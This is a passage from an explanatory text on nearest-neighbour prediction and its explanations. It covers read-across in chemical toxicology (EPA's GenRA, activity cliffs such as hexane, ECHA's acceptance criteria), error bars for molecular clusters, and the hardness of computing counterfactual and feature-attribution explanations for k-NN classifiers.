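*Read-across* means predicting the effects of an untested chemical from tests on similar ones. Toxicologists call the query the *target substance* and the past cases *source substances* or *analogues*. The outcome is the result of a particular test, such as whether the chemical damages rats' livers. *Guidance on the use of read-across for chemical safety assessment* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), calls read-across the most common alternative to animal testing. The review *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical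 Structures* counts k-NN, often with k = 1, as one form of read-across. In most regulatory cases, however, an expert picks the analogues and writes an argument for their relevance, and a regulator examines both.

A report by the Nordic Council of Ministers describes a typical case. Nobody had tested whether the preservative isobutylparaben harms the sperm of rats exposed to it around birth, so regulators relied on studies of butylparaben. The two molecules contain the same atoms and differ only in the shape of their four-carbon tail, which is straight in butylparaben and branched in isobutylparaben.

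### GenRA, from molecule to prediction

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers an automated version called *generalised read-across*, or GenRA, in its public database of chemicals. GenRA is k-NN with a distance suited to molecules.

The program first turns each molecule into a *fingerprint*, a row of ones and zeros that records which structural fragments it contains. Real fingerprints often have hundreds or thousands of positions. An invented one with eight is enough to compare the two parabens:

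| Fragment | Butylparaben | Isobutylparaben |
|---|---|---|
| Benzene ring | 1 | 1 |
| Hydroxyl group on the ring | 1 | 1 |
| Ester group | 1 | 1 |
| Straight chain of four carbons | 1 | 0 |
| Branched carbon chain | 0 | 1 |
| Chlorine | 0 | 0 |
| Nitrogen | 0 | 0 |
| Sulphur | 0 | 0 |

The program then calculates the *Jaccard similarity*, which chemists usually call the Tanimoto coefficient:

J = (fragments that both molecules contain) ÷ (fragments that at least one of them contains)

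The two parabens share three of the five fragments found in either, so J = 3/5 = 0.6. J is 1 for identical fingerprints and 0 for molecules with no fragment in common, and 1 − J serves as a distance. Fragments that both molecules lack do not count. If they did, the similarity here would be 6/8, and adding a question about mercury, which neither contains, would raise it to 7/9. Because most molecules lack most fragments, counting shared absences would make almost any two look alike.

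Next, GenRA searches for neighbours among the chemicals that have animal data. *Sourcing data on chemical properties and hazard data*, a guide to the EPA database, puts their number at just over 1,000. The EPA has reduced the results from ten types of study to yes-or-no effects, such as liver damage in a chronic study. A thousand chemicals is a small number for a database of this kind, so the nearest tested chemical may not be very similar to the new one.

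Finally, the program averages the neighbours' outcomes, weighting each by its similarity to the target, as *Implementing In Vitro Bioactivity Data to Modernize Priority Setting of Chemical Inventories* describes:

prediction = (J₁y₁ + J₂y₂ + … + Jₖyₖ) ÷ (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₖ)

GenRA's formula is the weighted sum from the flat example, with similarity in place of inverse distance, and this can change the prediction. Suppose the closest analogue has a similarity of 0.9 and is toxic, while three others have a similarity of 0.4 and are not. GenRA's formula gives 0.9 ÷ 2.1 = 0.43, so with a cutoff of one half the prediction is "not toxic". If distance is 1 minus similarity, inverse distances would give the close analogue a weight of 10 and the others 1.67 each, for a result of 0.67 and a prediction of "toxic". Many chemists would probably also trust the close analogue.

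The same formula can predict a dose. Toxic doses range over several orders of magnitude, so modellers usually average their logarithms. For example, one analogue might have a similarity of 0.8 and a lethal dose of 200 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and another a similarity of 0.4 and a lethal dose of 2,000. The predicted lethal dose is then about 430. Averaging the doses directly would give 800, because the less toxic analogue's larger dose would dominate the average.

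### How often the neighbours are right

A simple test of the underlying idea used a single neighbour. *Predicting toxicity of chemicals* reports how often 3,024 chemicals gave the same result for skin sensitisation (the process that leads to contact allergies) as their closest tested neighbour. Raising the required similarity improved the agreement, but left more and more chemicals without a neighbour:

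| Minimum similarity | Chemicals with a neighbour | Share of all 3,024 | Same result as the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2,288 | 76% | 80% |
| 85% | 1,738 | 57% | 84% |
| 90% | 1,189 | 39% | 85% |
| 95% | 525 | 17% | 92% |

Even at the lowest threshold, the neighbour predicted a chemical's result as well as tests on mice and on guinea pigs predict each other. But only about a fifth of the substances in the European registration data behind this test counted as sensitisers, so always answering "no" would also have been right about 80 per cent of the time. The better evidence for the method is that agreement rises with similarity.

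Imran Shah, Jie Liu and colleagues introduced GenRA in 2016 and tested its yes-or-no predictions on about 600 chemicals with animal data. They compared neighbours chosen by structure with neighbours chosen by *bioactivity*, meaning how the chemicals had behaved in 821 laboratory tests on cells and proteins. Neighbours chosen by bioactivity often gave better predictions. In *Mechanistic read-across comes of age* (2025), Hartung and Rovida likewise say that toxicity is often more consistent among chemicals grouped by common bioactivity than among those grouped by structure alone. GenRA users can now choose structural or bioactivity fingerprints.

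Doses turned out to be harder to predict. In 2019 George Helman, Grace Patlewicz and Shah applied GenRA to 1,014 chemicals, using up to ten neighbours for each. They predicted the lowest dose at which harm appeared in animals, and measured the share of the variation between chemicals that the predictions explained:

| Type of harm | All chemicals together | Average within clusters of similar chemicals |
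|---|---|---|
| General (systemic) | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| To development | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| To reproduction | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Blocking of cholinesterase, an enzyme that nerves need | 0.43 | 0.79 |

The figures for all chemicals are low. One reason may be that the program accepted neighbours with a similarity of only 0.05, which is very low. Cholinesterase had the best result, probably because many of the chemicals that block it are insecticides that work in the same way. The figures in the second column look much better, but some clusters contained only two chemicals, too few to give a reliable share of explained variation. They still suggest that GenRA works well in some chemical families and poorly in others, so a user needs to know how it has performed for chemicals like the target.

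### Hexane and its harmless neighbours

An *activity cliff* is a pair of molecules with almost the same structure but very different effects. Hexane and heptane, two solvents found in petrol, are one example. Both are plain chains of carbon atoms with hydrogen attached, six carbons long in hexane and seven in heptane. Hexane damages the nerves of the arms and legs, as doctors discovered when workers who used glues containing it lost feeling and strength in their limbs. In 1980, Takeuchi and colleagues exposed rats to 3,000 parts per million of pentane (five carbons), hexane or heptane for 12 hours a day over 16 weeks. Only hexane slowed the signals in the rats' nerves.

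The difference arises in the body, which oxidises hexane at the second carbon from each end. The product, 2,5-hexanedione, has two reactive groups at the right spacing to form a ring with part of a nerve protein, and this damages the nerve fibre. The matching positions are too close together in pentane and too far apart in heptane.

Structural similarity gives no hint of this. A common type, the *Morgan fingerprint*, records the surroundings of each atom out to two bonds. By this method hexane has seven distinct patterns, and heptane has the same seven and one more, so J = 7/8, or about 0.88. Pentane and hexane share six patterns out of eight, for a similarity of 0.75. If hexane were the untested chemical and pentane and heptane its neighbours, GenRA's formula would give a prediction of exactly zero, and the vote for "no nerve damage" would be unanimous. (Heptane and octane have identical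 Morgan fingerprints of this kind, so the program cannot tell them apart at all.)

Cliffs like this violate the assumption behind every nearest-neighbour method that similar cases have similar outcomes. More data helps only if someone happens to test a chemical on the same side of the cliff as the one being predicted, which for hexane means testing hexane itself.

Cronin and Schultz (2026), in *Read-across for toxicological data gap filling*, explain that similarity scores tend to miss activity cliffs because they are not based on mechanisms. They say most cliffs come from a change in how a chemical acts or in what the body turns it into, so an assessor needs biological information to see them. They expect cliffs to be most prominent in complex long-term effects, particularly on organs, but concede that little is known about how common cliffs are.

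A different distance measure could remove this cliff. If the features included the substances the body makes from each chemical, hexane would no longer be so close to heptane. But somebody would have to know or predict those substances first, and Cronin and Schultz consider the current software for predicting them limited.

### What regulators require besides similarity

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, requires companies to submit safety data on the substances they make or import. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) checks the submissions. Under ECHA's *Read-Across Assessment Framework (RAAF)* (2017), structural similarity is necessary but not sufficient. The company must also give a hypothesis that explains why the prediction is possible, and it can take one of two forms:

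- The body or the environment turns both substances into the same compound, which causes the effect. The company then has to show that nothing else in either substance matters.
- The organism meets different compounds, but they have the same type of effect. The company has to explain the mechanism.

For hexane, either form would require the company to consider what the body does with the solvent, whereas a list of neighbours would not. The framework also requires companies to discuss how the molecules differ. Those differences must either have no effect on the property or change it in a regular way. In 2014 the agency's Board of Appeal likewise said that companies should explain how and why the similar properties follow from the similar structure, as ECHA's *Board of Appeal's latest decision emphasises the importance of fully justifying read-across* (2014) reports.

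The isobutylparaben case took the second form. When a case of this form relies on one source substance, ECHA assesses nine points, four that apply to every single-analogue argument and five specific to this form. ECHA repeats the assessment for every property because a good analogue for skin irritation may be a bad one for cancer, so each property needs its own distance, in the sense used for the wines.

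The source data must also be good enough. Cronin and Schultz say that the results should concern the same effect as the one being predicted, and should ideally come from a study that followed an official test guideline and Good Laboratory Practice, a quality standard for laboratories. Impurities can matter too, so ECHA first checks what the target and source substances consist of. If the documents contain too little information to assess, ECHA can reject the argument at that stage, and it does not do extra research to strengthen a weak argument.

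EFSA's guidance puts more emphasis on uncertainty. The assessor decides at the start how much uncertainty the decision can tolerate and later examines how much each step has added. If the total is too high, the assessor looks for further evidence, preferably without using animals, or falls back on data about the target itself. Bennekou and colleagues accept a weaker argument that a chemical is harmful than that it is safe, because wrongly calling it harmful is the more cautious error. The isobutylparaben prediction could therefore rest on a weaker argument, since its purpose was to identify a hazard, while a prediction that hexane is harmless would have needed a stronger one.

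It is still unclear how much uncertainty is too much. *A Scheme for the Assessment and Definition of Tolerable Uncertainty in Read-Across*, also by Cronin and Schultz, proposes grading seven factors and learning the acceptable level from past read-across predictions. Past cases would then set the standard for a method that itself relies on past cases, which seems reasonable as long as the accepted predictions were mostly right.

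Experts can also adjust an analogue's result before using it, which GenRA's averaging does not allow. To set a safe daily intake for chlorate, a contaminant of food and water, EFSA started from evidence on people exposed to the related chemical perchlorate. It then corrected for the difference in strength between the two, which it estimated from rat studies. But experts can choose analogues after seeing their results, and a company that wants to show its product is safe has a motive to prefer harmless ones. Bennekou and colleagues therefore want assessors to select analogues by a transparent rule and to document any expert judgement. An automated search such as GenRA's would make the selection easier to check, even if an expert then discarded some of the neighbours.

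### Why ECHA rejects about half of these arguments

Companies need ECHA's approval before they carry out certain animal studies under REACH. In some of their proposals, they use read-across to avoid a study, or plan to test a few members of a group and predict the results for the rest. Ball and colleagues (2016), in *Toward Good Read-Across Practice (GRAP) Guidance*, found read-across in 81 of 388 such proposals, of which ECHA approved 50 at least in part. In one case, ECHA accepted an analogue for a 90-day study in mammals but not for a study of earthworms. In many of the approvals, ECHA reminded the company that it had agreed only to the testing plan and that the company would still need to justify the prediction once the results were in.

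In a larger count, covering proposals submitted between 2008 and August 2023, ECHA accepted 49 per cent of the 304 read-across arguments on which it published decisions. Arguments from a group of substances succeeded more often than those from a single analogue. This may be because data on the members of a group can be checked against each other, but it may also be because companies that can assemble a group have more data.

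ECHA gives similar reasons for rejection when it checks completed registrations. A presentation by EFSA (2025) lists poor documentation, insufficient identification of the substances, weak hypotheses, missing or low-quality supporting data, poor source studies, and a lack of data on how the body absorbs, changes and excretes the chemicals. In one decision, a company used data on a mixture of three related solvents to make predictions about a substance called DMG because the two had "almost identical measured values" for short-term toxicity to fish. Despite this close agreement on one test, ECHA objected that studies on the source mixture were inadequate or unreliable.

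Most of these faults concern the evidence for a prediction, and the prediction may still have been correct. The 49 per cent therefore measures how often an explanation by similar cases satisfied a reader who knew the subject and could reject it, not how often the predictions were correct. Satisfying such a reader is a much harder test than the ratings in the drink-driving experiments.

### Error bars for molecular clusters

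Nearest-neighbour prediction is more likely to work when the outcome changes smoothly with the inputs. Sulphuric acid and water molecules in the air stick together in clusters, some of which grow into the particles on which cloud droplets form. To predict which clusters will grow, chemists need to know how strongly each is bound, but accurate quantum-mechanical calculations of this are slow. In *Fast and Interpretable Machine Learning Modelling of Atmospheric Molecular Clusters*, Seppäläinen, Kubečka and colleagues (2025) estimated a cluster's binding energy from its 12 nearest neighbours among clusters with known energies.

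They described each cluster by a long list of numbers that record the distances and angles between its atoms. To avoid distance concentration, they used metric learning to find the distance that best predicts each cluster's energy from the other clusters. They also made the prediction easier by first estimating the energy with a fast, approximate calculation and using the neighbours to predict only the correction, much as in the analogue ensemble for weather.

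With 13,000 past cases, predicting the energy directly gave an average error of 3.86 kilocalories per mole. Predicting the correction reduced the error almost to 1, which chemists regard as accurate enough for most purposes. Kernel ridge regression did better, at 0.46. Like k-NN, it computes a weighted sum of past outcomes, but it uses all 13,000 cases and some of the weights can be negative, so there is no short list of neighbours to show. At 5,000 past cases, it already took about 100 times as long to train as the slowest k-NN version.

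The neighbours also give an error bar. Seppäläinen and colleagues took the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the neighbours' values, which should contain the true value half the time. For most of the ten clusters they selected, the true value was inside the range or close to it. A stricter check used all 3,471 clusters that the model had not seen. If the percentiles are right, 5 per cent of true values should fall below the neighbours' 5th percentile, half below the median, and so on. The observed shares followed these targets closely, though the paper shows them in a graph and gives no figure for the error.

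This is good evidence that the ranges are right on average, but they could still be too wide for some kinds of cluster and too narrow for others. Twelve neighbours are also too few to estimate extremes such as the 5th percentile reliably. Even if the true value behaved exactly like one more neighbour, it would fall below all 12 one time in 13, or almost 8 per cent of the time. Seppäläinen and colleagues acknowledge that small neighbourhoods give inaccurate ranges and suggest using more neighbours to estimate them.

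They tested the error bars on clusters similar to those in the file. When they removed the largest clusters from the file and predicted those clusters' corrections, the average error was 1.63, compared with 0.63 for kernel ridge regression. They did not report whether the error bars widened to reflect the larger error.

Chemists can inspect the neighbours as three-dimensional structures. In the three examples that Seppäläinen and colleagues show, the neighbours have a similar composition to the query, which is a useful check on the learned distance. The check is partial because the distance combines the original measurements into up to 50 new axes, and a chemist cannot see from the pictures why one cluster ranked above another. The study did not test whether chemists could spot a bad prediction by looking at its neighbours.

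Error bars of this kind would not have helped with hexane. They measure how much the neighbours differ from one another, which is a fair guide to how much the query may differ from them only if the outcome changes smoothly between similar substances. Neither pentane nor heptane causes nerve damage, so the error bar around the wrong prediction would have had zero width.

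## A handwritten 4 that could be a 9: which features decided

A chemist can usually spot the difference between two molecules side by side, but this is harder when cases have hundreds of features and none of them means much alone. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, here either black or white. With k = 1, the program correctly classifies one image as a 4 because its nearest neighbour is a 4. Changing 13 particular pixels makes a 9 the nearest neighbour, so the program classifies the changed image as a 9.

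Someone who asks why the image was classified as a 4 and is shown its nearest neighbour sees another 4, but not which pixels kept the image from being classified as a 9. Those are the 13 pixels, which lie where the two digits differ in structure.

So few pixels are enough because each switch can change the image's distance from both the nearest 4 and the nearest 9. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the image differs from the 4 in 40 pixels and from the 9 in 60. Switching a pixel where it matches the 4 but not the 9 moves it one pixel further from the 4 and one pixel closer to the 9. After ten switches it is 50 pixels from each, and after the eleventh it is closer to the 9. It still differs from that 9 in 49 pixels, so it need not look much like a 9. In a real data set, the image must also end up closer to a 9 than to any of the other 4s, which can take more switches.

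### Counterfactuals and sufficient reasons

Write f(x) for the class that the program predicts for a query x. A *counterfactual* is a changed query y with

f(y) ≠ f(x)

and people usually want the one with the smallest distance from x. For the handwritten 4, it is the image with 13 pixels changed.

A *sufficient reason* is a set S of features that guarantees the prediction:

f(y) = f(x) for every y that has the same values as x on the features in S

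The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, but it doesn't show which features decided the prediction. A sufficient reason is *minimal* if leaving out any one feature makes it insufficient. It is *smallest* if no other sufficient reason has fewer features.

Barceló and colleagues illustrate the difference with three yes-or-no features. The file contains all eight possible cases and k is 1, so each query gets the label of the identical past case. A case is positive if feature 3 and at least one of the other two features are 1, which makes (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,1) positive and the other five negative.

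The query (0,0,0) is negative. The set {3} is a sufficient reason because every case with a 0 in the third place is negative. The set {1,2} is also sufficient because both cases with zeros in the first two places, (0,0,0) and (0,0,1), are negative. Neither feature 1 nor feature 2 is enough alone, since (0,1,1) has a 0 in the first place and (1,0,1) has a 0 in the second, and both are positive. Both {3} and {1,2} are therefore minimal, but {3} is the smallest.

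A program can find a minimal reason by starting with all the features and dropping each one in turn if the rest are still sufficient. If it tries dropping feature 1 first, then 2, then 3, it ends with {3}. If it tries dropping feature 3 first, it ends with {1,2}. Two users could get reasons with no features in common for the same prediction, only because their columns were in a different order.

A counterfactual has to change at least one feature in every sufficient reason, because a sufficient reason left unchanged guarantees the same prediction. In this example, it must change feature 3 and either feature 1 or feature 2, so the closest counterfactuals are (1,0,1) and (0,1,1).

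### Which explanations are quick to compute

Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard it is to find these explanations under three distance measures. The straight-line (Euclidean) distance is the one used in the flat example. The *city-block* distance adds up the differences in each feature without squaring them. The *Hamming* distance counts the yes-or-no features on which two cases differ.

| Explanation | k | Straight-line | City-block | Hamming |
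|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest counterfactual | 1 | fast | hard | hard |
| Closest counterfactual | 3 or more | fast | hard | hard |
| A minimal sufficient reason | 1 | fast | fast | fast |
| A minimal sufficient reason | 3 or more | fast | hard | hard |
| The smallest sufficient reason | 1 | hard | hard | hard |
| The smallest sufficient reason | 3 or more | hard | hard | harder still |

"Fast" means that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. "Hard" means NP-hard or the equivalent, so a fast method that always worked would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. In the bottom right-hand cell, a program cannot even check a proposed answer fast, unless those other problems also have fast methods.

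Speed also depends on k being small. Under the straight-line distance, the program goes through every combination of past cases that could win the vote. With 500 past cases in each class, there are 500 combinations when k = 1 and about 2.6 trillion when k = 5. Barceló and colleagues give evidence that no method for finding counterfactuals can avoid this kind of growth with k.

The choice of distance matters because it determines whether a small change in one feature helps change the prediction. Suppose the query has the value 0 on some feature, a past case of its own class has 9 and a case of the other class has 10. Under the city-block distance, moving the query from 0 to 9 brings it closer to both cases by the same amount, so only the step from 9 to 10 helps. The program has to decide for each feature whether that last step justifies the large change needed to reach it. This is the knapsack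 problem, which involves packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit, and it is hard even when the file contains just one case of each class.

Under the straight-line distance, the difference between the squared distances to two cases determines which is closer. At a value y, this difference is (y − 9)² − (y − 10)² = 2y − 19, which rises at a constant rate of 2 per unit of y. The boundary between any two cases is therefore flat, and finding the closest point behind a set of flat boundaries is a standard problem with a fast solution.

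A black-and-white pixel cannot move part of the way, so the Hamming distance has the same all-or-nothing character. (On such images, the squared straight-line distance equals the Hamming distance, and the two pick the same neighbours. The search is easier under the straight-line distance only because the answer may contain grey pixels.)

With k = 1, testing whether a set of features is sufficient is easy even for the two awkward distances. For each past case of the other class, the program builds an artificial query that keeps the original values on the chosen features and copies the past case on the rest. If none of these queries gets the other class, no query with the same values on the chosen features will, because no change to the remaining features favours a past case more than copying it. With k = 3, two cases of the other class have to be close to the query at once, and copying one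 may move the query away from the other.

In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) asked whether a program could at least get close to the best counterfactual. They scored each candidate by how far its prediction was from the requested one, plus a penalty for the size of the change. For k-NN with yes-or-no features, they proved that no fast method can guarantee a score within even an exponentially large factor of the best one, unless all those other problems have fast solutions too.

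This is less of a problem when a classifier uses only one neighbour. The nearest past case of the other class is then itself a counterfactual, since it is its own nearest neighbour, and one search of the file finds it. At worst, it differs from the original query in every feature when changing one would have been enough. With three neighbours there is no such fallback, and the proof by Barceló and colleagues implies that it can be hard even to establish whether *any* query would get the other class.

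### What solvers manage in practice

These results concern the worst case, and real files may be much easier. Barceló and colleagues therefore gave the k = 1 problem to general-purpose solvers. For black-and-white images, a 9 is nearer than a 4 if the changed image matches the 9 on more than half of the pixels where the 9 and the 4 differ. The solver needs one such condition for each pair of a 9 and a 4, or 250,000 for 500 images of each digit. It then looks for the smallest number of changes that makes some 9 nearer than every 4.

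Computing explanations with hundreds of features took under two minutes on a 2020 laptop. The paper's introduction mentions thousands of past cases, but its discussion of the results mentions only up to a thousand, and the lower figure is safer to plan with. An integer-programming solver handled larger problems than a logic solver did, although it ran eight threads and the logic solver only one.

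For larger k, *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* (2023) introduced an optimisation model that worked on small sets of past cases but slowed down on larger ones. *Optimal counterfactual explanations for k-Nearest Neighbors using Mathematical Optimization and Constraint Programming* (Contardo, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2023) made it considerably faster for the city-block distance. Once the program has found any counterfactual, it can ignore past cases too far away to be neighbours of a closer counterfactual. It also starts with only a few of the cases that count against the changed prediction and groups together many of those that count for it. If the answer fails on the full set, the program adds the cases that caused the failure, splits groups where necessary and solves again.

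They tested this on samples of up to 4,000 past cases from nine data sets, with k from 5 to 35, and allowed an hour for each problem. A bank clerk with a customer waiting needs an answer sooner, though an hour may be fine for a researcher.

### Rewriting the vote as comparisons between pairs

In *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) compute a feature attribution instead of running the search.

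The vote can also be described in terms of distance. With k = 3, the class whose second-nearest case is closer to the query wins, because it is the first to get two votes. In general, the q-th nearest case of each class counts, with q = (k + 1)/2. For the flat, the second-nearest sale within a month is C, at a distance of 2.0, and the second-nearest slow sale is D, at 2.5, so the prediction is "yes".

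For every pair of a "yes" case u and a "no" case v, the program computes

z = (x − m) · w, where m = (u + v)/2 and w = 2(u − v)

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers feature by feature and adding up the products. The result, z, equals the squared distance to the "no" case v minus the squared distance to the "yes" case u, so it is positive when the "yes" case is nearer. For each "no" case, the program takes the q-th largest z among the "yes" cases. It then takes the q-th smallest of these values, which is positive exactly when k-NN predicts "yes".

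Bley and colleagues call this a neural network because each z is a weighted sum of the features and two further layers combine the sums by rank. It needs no training and does not change any predictions.

In the agent's units of ten square metres and five minutes, the flat is at (7.0, 2.0), C at (8.6, 0.8) and D at (5.5, 4.0). The midpoint m is (7.05, 2.4) and w is (6.2, −6.4), which gives

floor area: (7.0 − 7.05) × 6.2 = −0.31

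walk: (2.0 − 2.4) × (−6.4) = +2.56

The total is 2.5² − 2.0² = 2.25. The short walk accounts for the "yes". Floor area counts slightly against the "yes", because 70 square metres is a little closer to D's 55 than to C's 86.

Bley and colleagues trace the network's output back to the features with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which divides the output among the inputs of the last layer, then among those of the layer before, and so on. Passing all of the output to the pair C and D gives the two scores above. Bley and colleagues recommend spreading it evenly over several cases on either side of the deciding ones. With k = 3, these are the three nearest of each class (the file has only two quick sales). They also give a weight of one fifth to a simpler score, which multiplies w by the query's difference from the average case.

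| How the program passes the score back | Floor area | Walk |
|---|---|---|
| To the deciding pair only | −0.31 | +2.56 |
| Evenly over the nearest cases of each class | +0.40 | +2.27 |
| Evenly, with the recommended mixture | +0.28 | +2.45 |

The walk has the most influence every time, but floor area changes from a reason against the prediction to a reason for it. Although the rewritten classifier is exact, its attributions depend on the chosen settings. Bley and colleagues chose their settings by testing them on artificial data.

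The sum over pairs splits into one sum for each class, so the program does not have to go through all the pairs. An explanation takes about as much computation as two predictions.

### Tests against general methods

The usual alternatives can be applied to any model. *Occlusion* replaces one feature with its average and records whether the output changes. *SHAP* removes features in many different orders and averages the effect of each. Both have trouble with k-NN because removing a single feature rarely changes which class wins the vote. Methods that rely on the slope of the output cannot work at all, because the result of a vote jumps from one class to the other and is flat everywhere else.

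Bley and colleagues compared the methods on 11 data sets. They removed each query's features in the order of importance given by the explanation, filled the gaps with plausible values, and recorded +1 when the prediction stayed the same and −1 when it changed. A low average means the explanation ranked the influential features first.

| Data set | k | Bley and colleagues | SHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
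| Pneumonia images | 7 | 0.189 | 0.850 | 0.880 |
| Breast images | 9 | 0.267 | 0.728 | 0.718 |
| Diabetes risk | 3 | 0.278 | 0.413 | 0.517 |
| Wine quality | 25 | 0.393 | 0.426 | 0.457 |
| Raisins | 19 | 0.623 | 0.632 | 0.705 |
| Rice | 25 | 0.683 | 0.661 | 0.727 |
| Cars | 5 | 0.111 | 0.067 | 0.222 |

Their method was best on nine of the 11 datasets, and SHAP was best on rice and cars. The gaps are largest for the images, which have 784 features each. If every prediction changed only once, a score of 0.189 would mean that the change came after about 59 per cent of the pixels had been removed, and 0.850 after about 92 per cent. The lead on raisins is well within the reported variation. SHAP also used only ten random orders, and more would probably have improved it but taken longer. The method is therefore much better for images and at least competitive for ordinary tables, where SHAP may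 still be worth trying if time allows.

### Wine tasting and molecules

Bley and colleagues also used their approach to learn about data, applying it to relatives of k-NN that compute weighted sums over stored cases. One was a support vector machine that predicted whether tasters would rate a white Vinho Verde above or below 5 out of 10. (These wines are not from the three-varieties file.) In a nearly linear version of the model, the relations between chemistry and taste were mostly straight lines. In a more flexible version, moderate sugar appeared best in wines low in chloride, while more sugar appeared to steadily lower the rating of wines high in chloride. Acidity appeared to help sweet wines and harm dry ones. Bley and colleagues suggest that sugar may bring out the saltiness of the high-chloride wines. This is plausible, but the scores cannot prove it because they describe what the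 model learned.

The other model was kernel ridge regression, which predicted how unevenly electric charge is spread over a molecule. Bley and colleagues described each molecule first by the distances between its atoms, sorted by the elements involved, and then by the product of each pair's nuclear charges divided by the distance between them. Under both descriptions, the attributions highlighted oxygen atoms at the edge of the molecule, as a chemist would expect. But the model relied mainly on atoms far apart when given plain distances, and on close pairs of heavier atoms when the description included charges. A chemist who saw only one of these explanations could mistake an effect of the description for a fact about the molecule.

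### A simpler score

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, proposed a method simple enough to do almost by hand. The program finds a fixed number of nearest cases from the predicted class and the same number from the other class. For each feature, it averages the difference between the query and the cases in each group, then subtracts the predicted class's average from the other's. A feature gets a high score if the query's value is close to those of the predicted class and far from those of the other. The program then rescales the scores to a standard length. Bley and colleagues' score, without the mixture, makes nearly the same comparison with squared differences.

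With two cases from each class, the flat's floor area differs by an average of 1.1 units from that of the quick sales B and C, and by 0.9 from that of the slow sales A and D. For the walk, the averages are 1.0 and 1.2. Before rescaling, floor area therefore scores −0.2 and the walk +0.2, so they cancel out. With one case from each class, floor area scores −0.3 and the walk −0.4. Both features then count against the prediction because the nearest sale, A, was slow.

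Vascotto and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They slightly altered queries from five data sets, without changing the prediction, and measured how similar the ranking of the features stayed. On a scale where 100 means an identical ranking, their k-NN scores averaged between 52 and 83, compared with 79 to 98 for an established method on neural networks. They conclude that the method varies too much and depends on the number of cases, and they call for a new method. Some of the variation may be accurate, though, because small changes in a query can replace its neighbours, as the weather maps showed, and a faithful explanation should then change too.

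### One flat, four explanations

For the prediction that the flat will sell within a month, with k = 3, the methods in this section give these answers:

| Method | Answer |
|---|---|
| Closest counterfactual | "No" if the flat were 1.8 m² smaller and 0.9 minutes farther from the station |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Floor area and walk together |
| Bley and colleagues, recommended settings | Nearly all the walk, with a little support from floor area |
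| Vascotto and colleagues, two cases per class | The walk in favour, floor area equally against |

The counterfactual changes both features by almost the same number of units because C and D differ about equally on both. The attribution gives most of the credit to walking time because the flat is almost halfway between C and D in floor area but clearly nearer to C in walking time. Both explanations are correct, but a developer who is still drawing the plans needs the counterfactual, while a buyer who wants to know what is good about this flat learns more from the attribution.

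Disagreement is a bigger problem when two methods are meant to answer the same question, as the two attributions are. Vascotto and colleagues point out that there is no true explanation to compare them with. No single run of the program can show that +0.28 is the right attribution for floor area. But anyone can test a counterfactual by running the program on the changed query and seeing whether the prediction changes. One run can also refute a sufficient reason, though it cannot confirm one.

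### Changes that could not happen

A formal counterfactual only has to change the prediction, so it may involve an applicant becoming two years younger, or a 4 turning into a pattern that nobody would write. Contardo and colleagues let the user rule out some of these changes in advance, for example by fixing sex at birth and allowing age only to rise. Such rules apply to one feature at a time, so they would still permit a flat of 25 square metres with five bedrooms.

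For collections of decision trees, Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, dealt with odd combinations by steering the search towards cases with a low outlier score. According to Artelt and colleagues, such a check can make an easy search hard even for a simple linear classifier, and their overview lists no result for k-NN. The work they survey also does not account for causes. If buyers can normally get a larger flat by moving farther from the station, changing the walk while keeping the floor area fixed describes a choice that few of them have.

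With k-NN, a simple way to guarantee that a case is possible is to show a real one. The nearest miss from the Dublin pubs, the closest past case with the other outcome, certainly existed. But it usually differs from the query in more ways than necessary, and with k = 3 its own neighbours may outvote it.

The closest counterfactual is also fragile, because it lies just past the decision boundary. If the developer's flat turns out half a square metre larger than planned, or the agent adds one more sale to the file, the prediction can change back. A counterfactual further past the boundary is safer to act on.

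A sufficient reason is a set of features that fixes the prediction whatever values the other features take. With numerical features, that includes impossible values, such as a floor area of minus 500 square metres. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports the common criticism that such reasons are too rigid and can grow too large to be informative. A looser version requires only that the features fix the prediction with high probability. This is closer to what people usually mean by a reason, but the answer depends on which cases count as probable.

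### Does the model still explain itself?

Barceló and colleagues call the usual view that k-NN is self-interpretable "overly simplistic", and they are right about the features. The neighbours are still a built-in explanation of the vote, but any account of which features mattered is post hoc, as it would be for an opaque model.

k-NN has no general advantage over neural networks in finding the closest counterfactual. According to the overview by Artelt and colleagues, this is easy for a decision tree or a linear classifier. For k-NN with yes-or-no features, it is in the same class of hard problems as for a common type of neural network. An applicant who mainly wants to know what to change may therefore be better off with a decision tree, if it predicts about as well.

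## Image classifiers: neighbours used to explain a neural network

Neural networks are the usual choice for classifying photographs, but nobody can follow the millions of multiplications behind a single answer. Researchers therefore often let the network make the prediction and use neighbours only to explain it. Several experiments with images have found that such a post hoc explanation can reflect the network well and still mislead people about whether the answer is correct.

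### Fitting a simple formula around the query

Nugent and Cunningham's method from 2005 works with any model, because it needs only the model's answers. They trained a neural network to predict a drinker's breathalyser reading from the same kinds of features as in the Dublin pubs, such as weight and units of alcohol. To explain a prediction, their program does the following:

1. It invents drinkers by changing one feature of the query at a time, and runs the network on each of them.
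2. It fits a linear formula to the network's answers, giving the most weight to the invented drinkers closest to the query.
3. It takes the size of each coefficient in the formula as the weight of that feature in a distance.
4. It searches the real past cases for the nearest neighbour under that distance.

Suppose the formula adds 3 points to the reading for each unit of alcohol and subtracts 0.4 for each kilogram of body weight. A difference of one unit then counts as much in the search as a difference of 7.5 kilograms, so the neighbour will resemble the query mainly in how much alcohol he drank.

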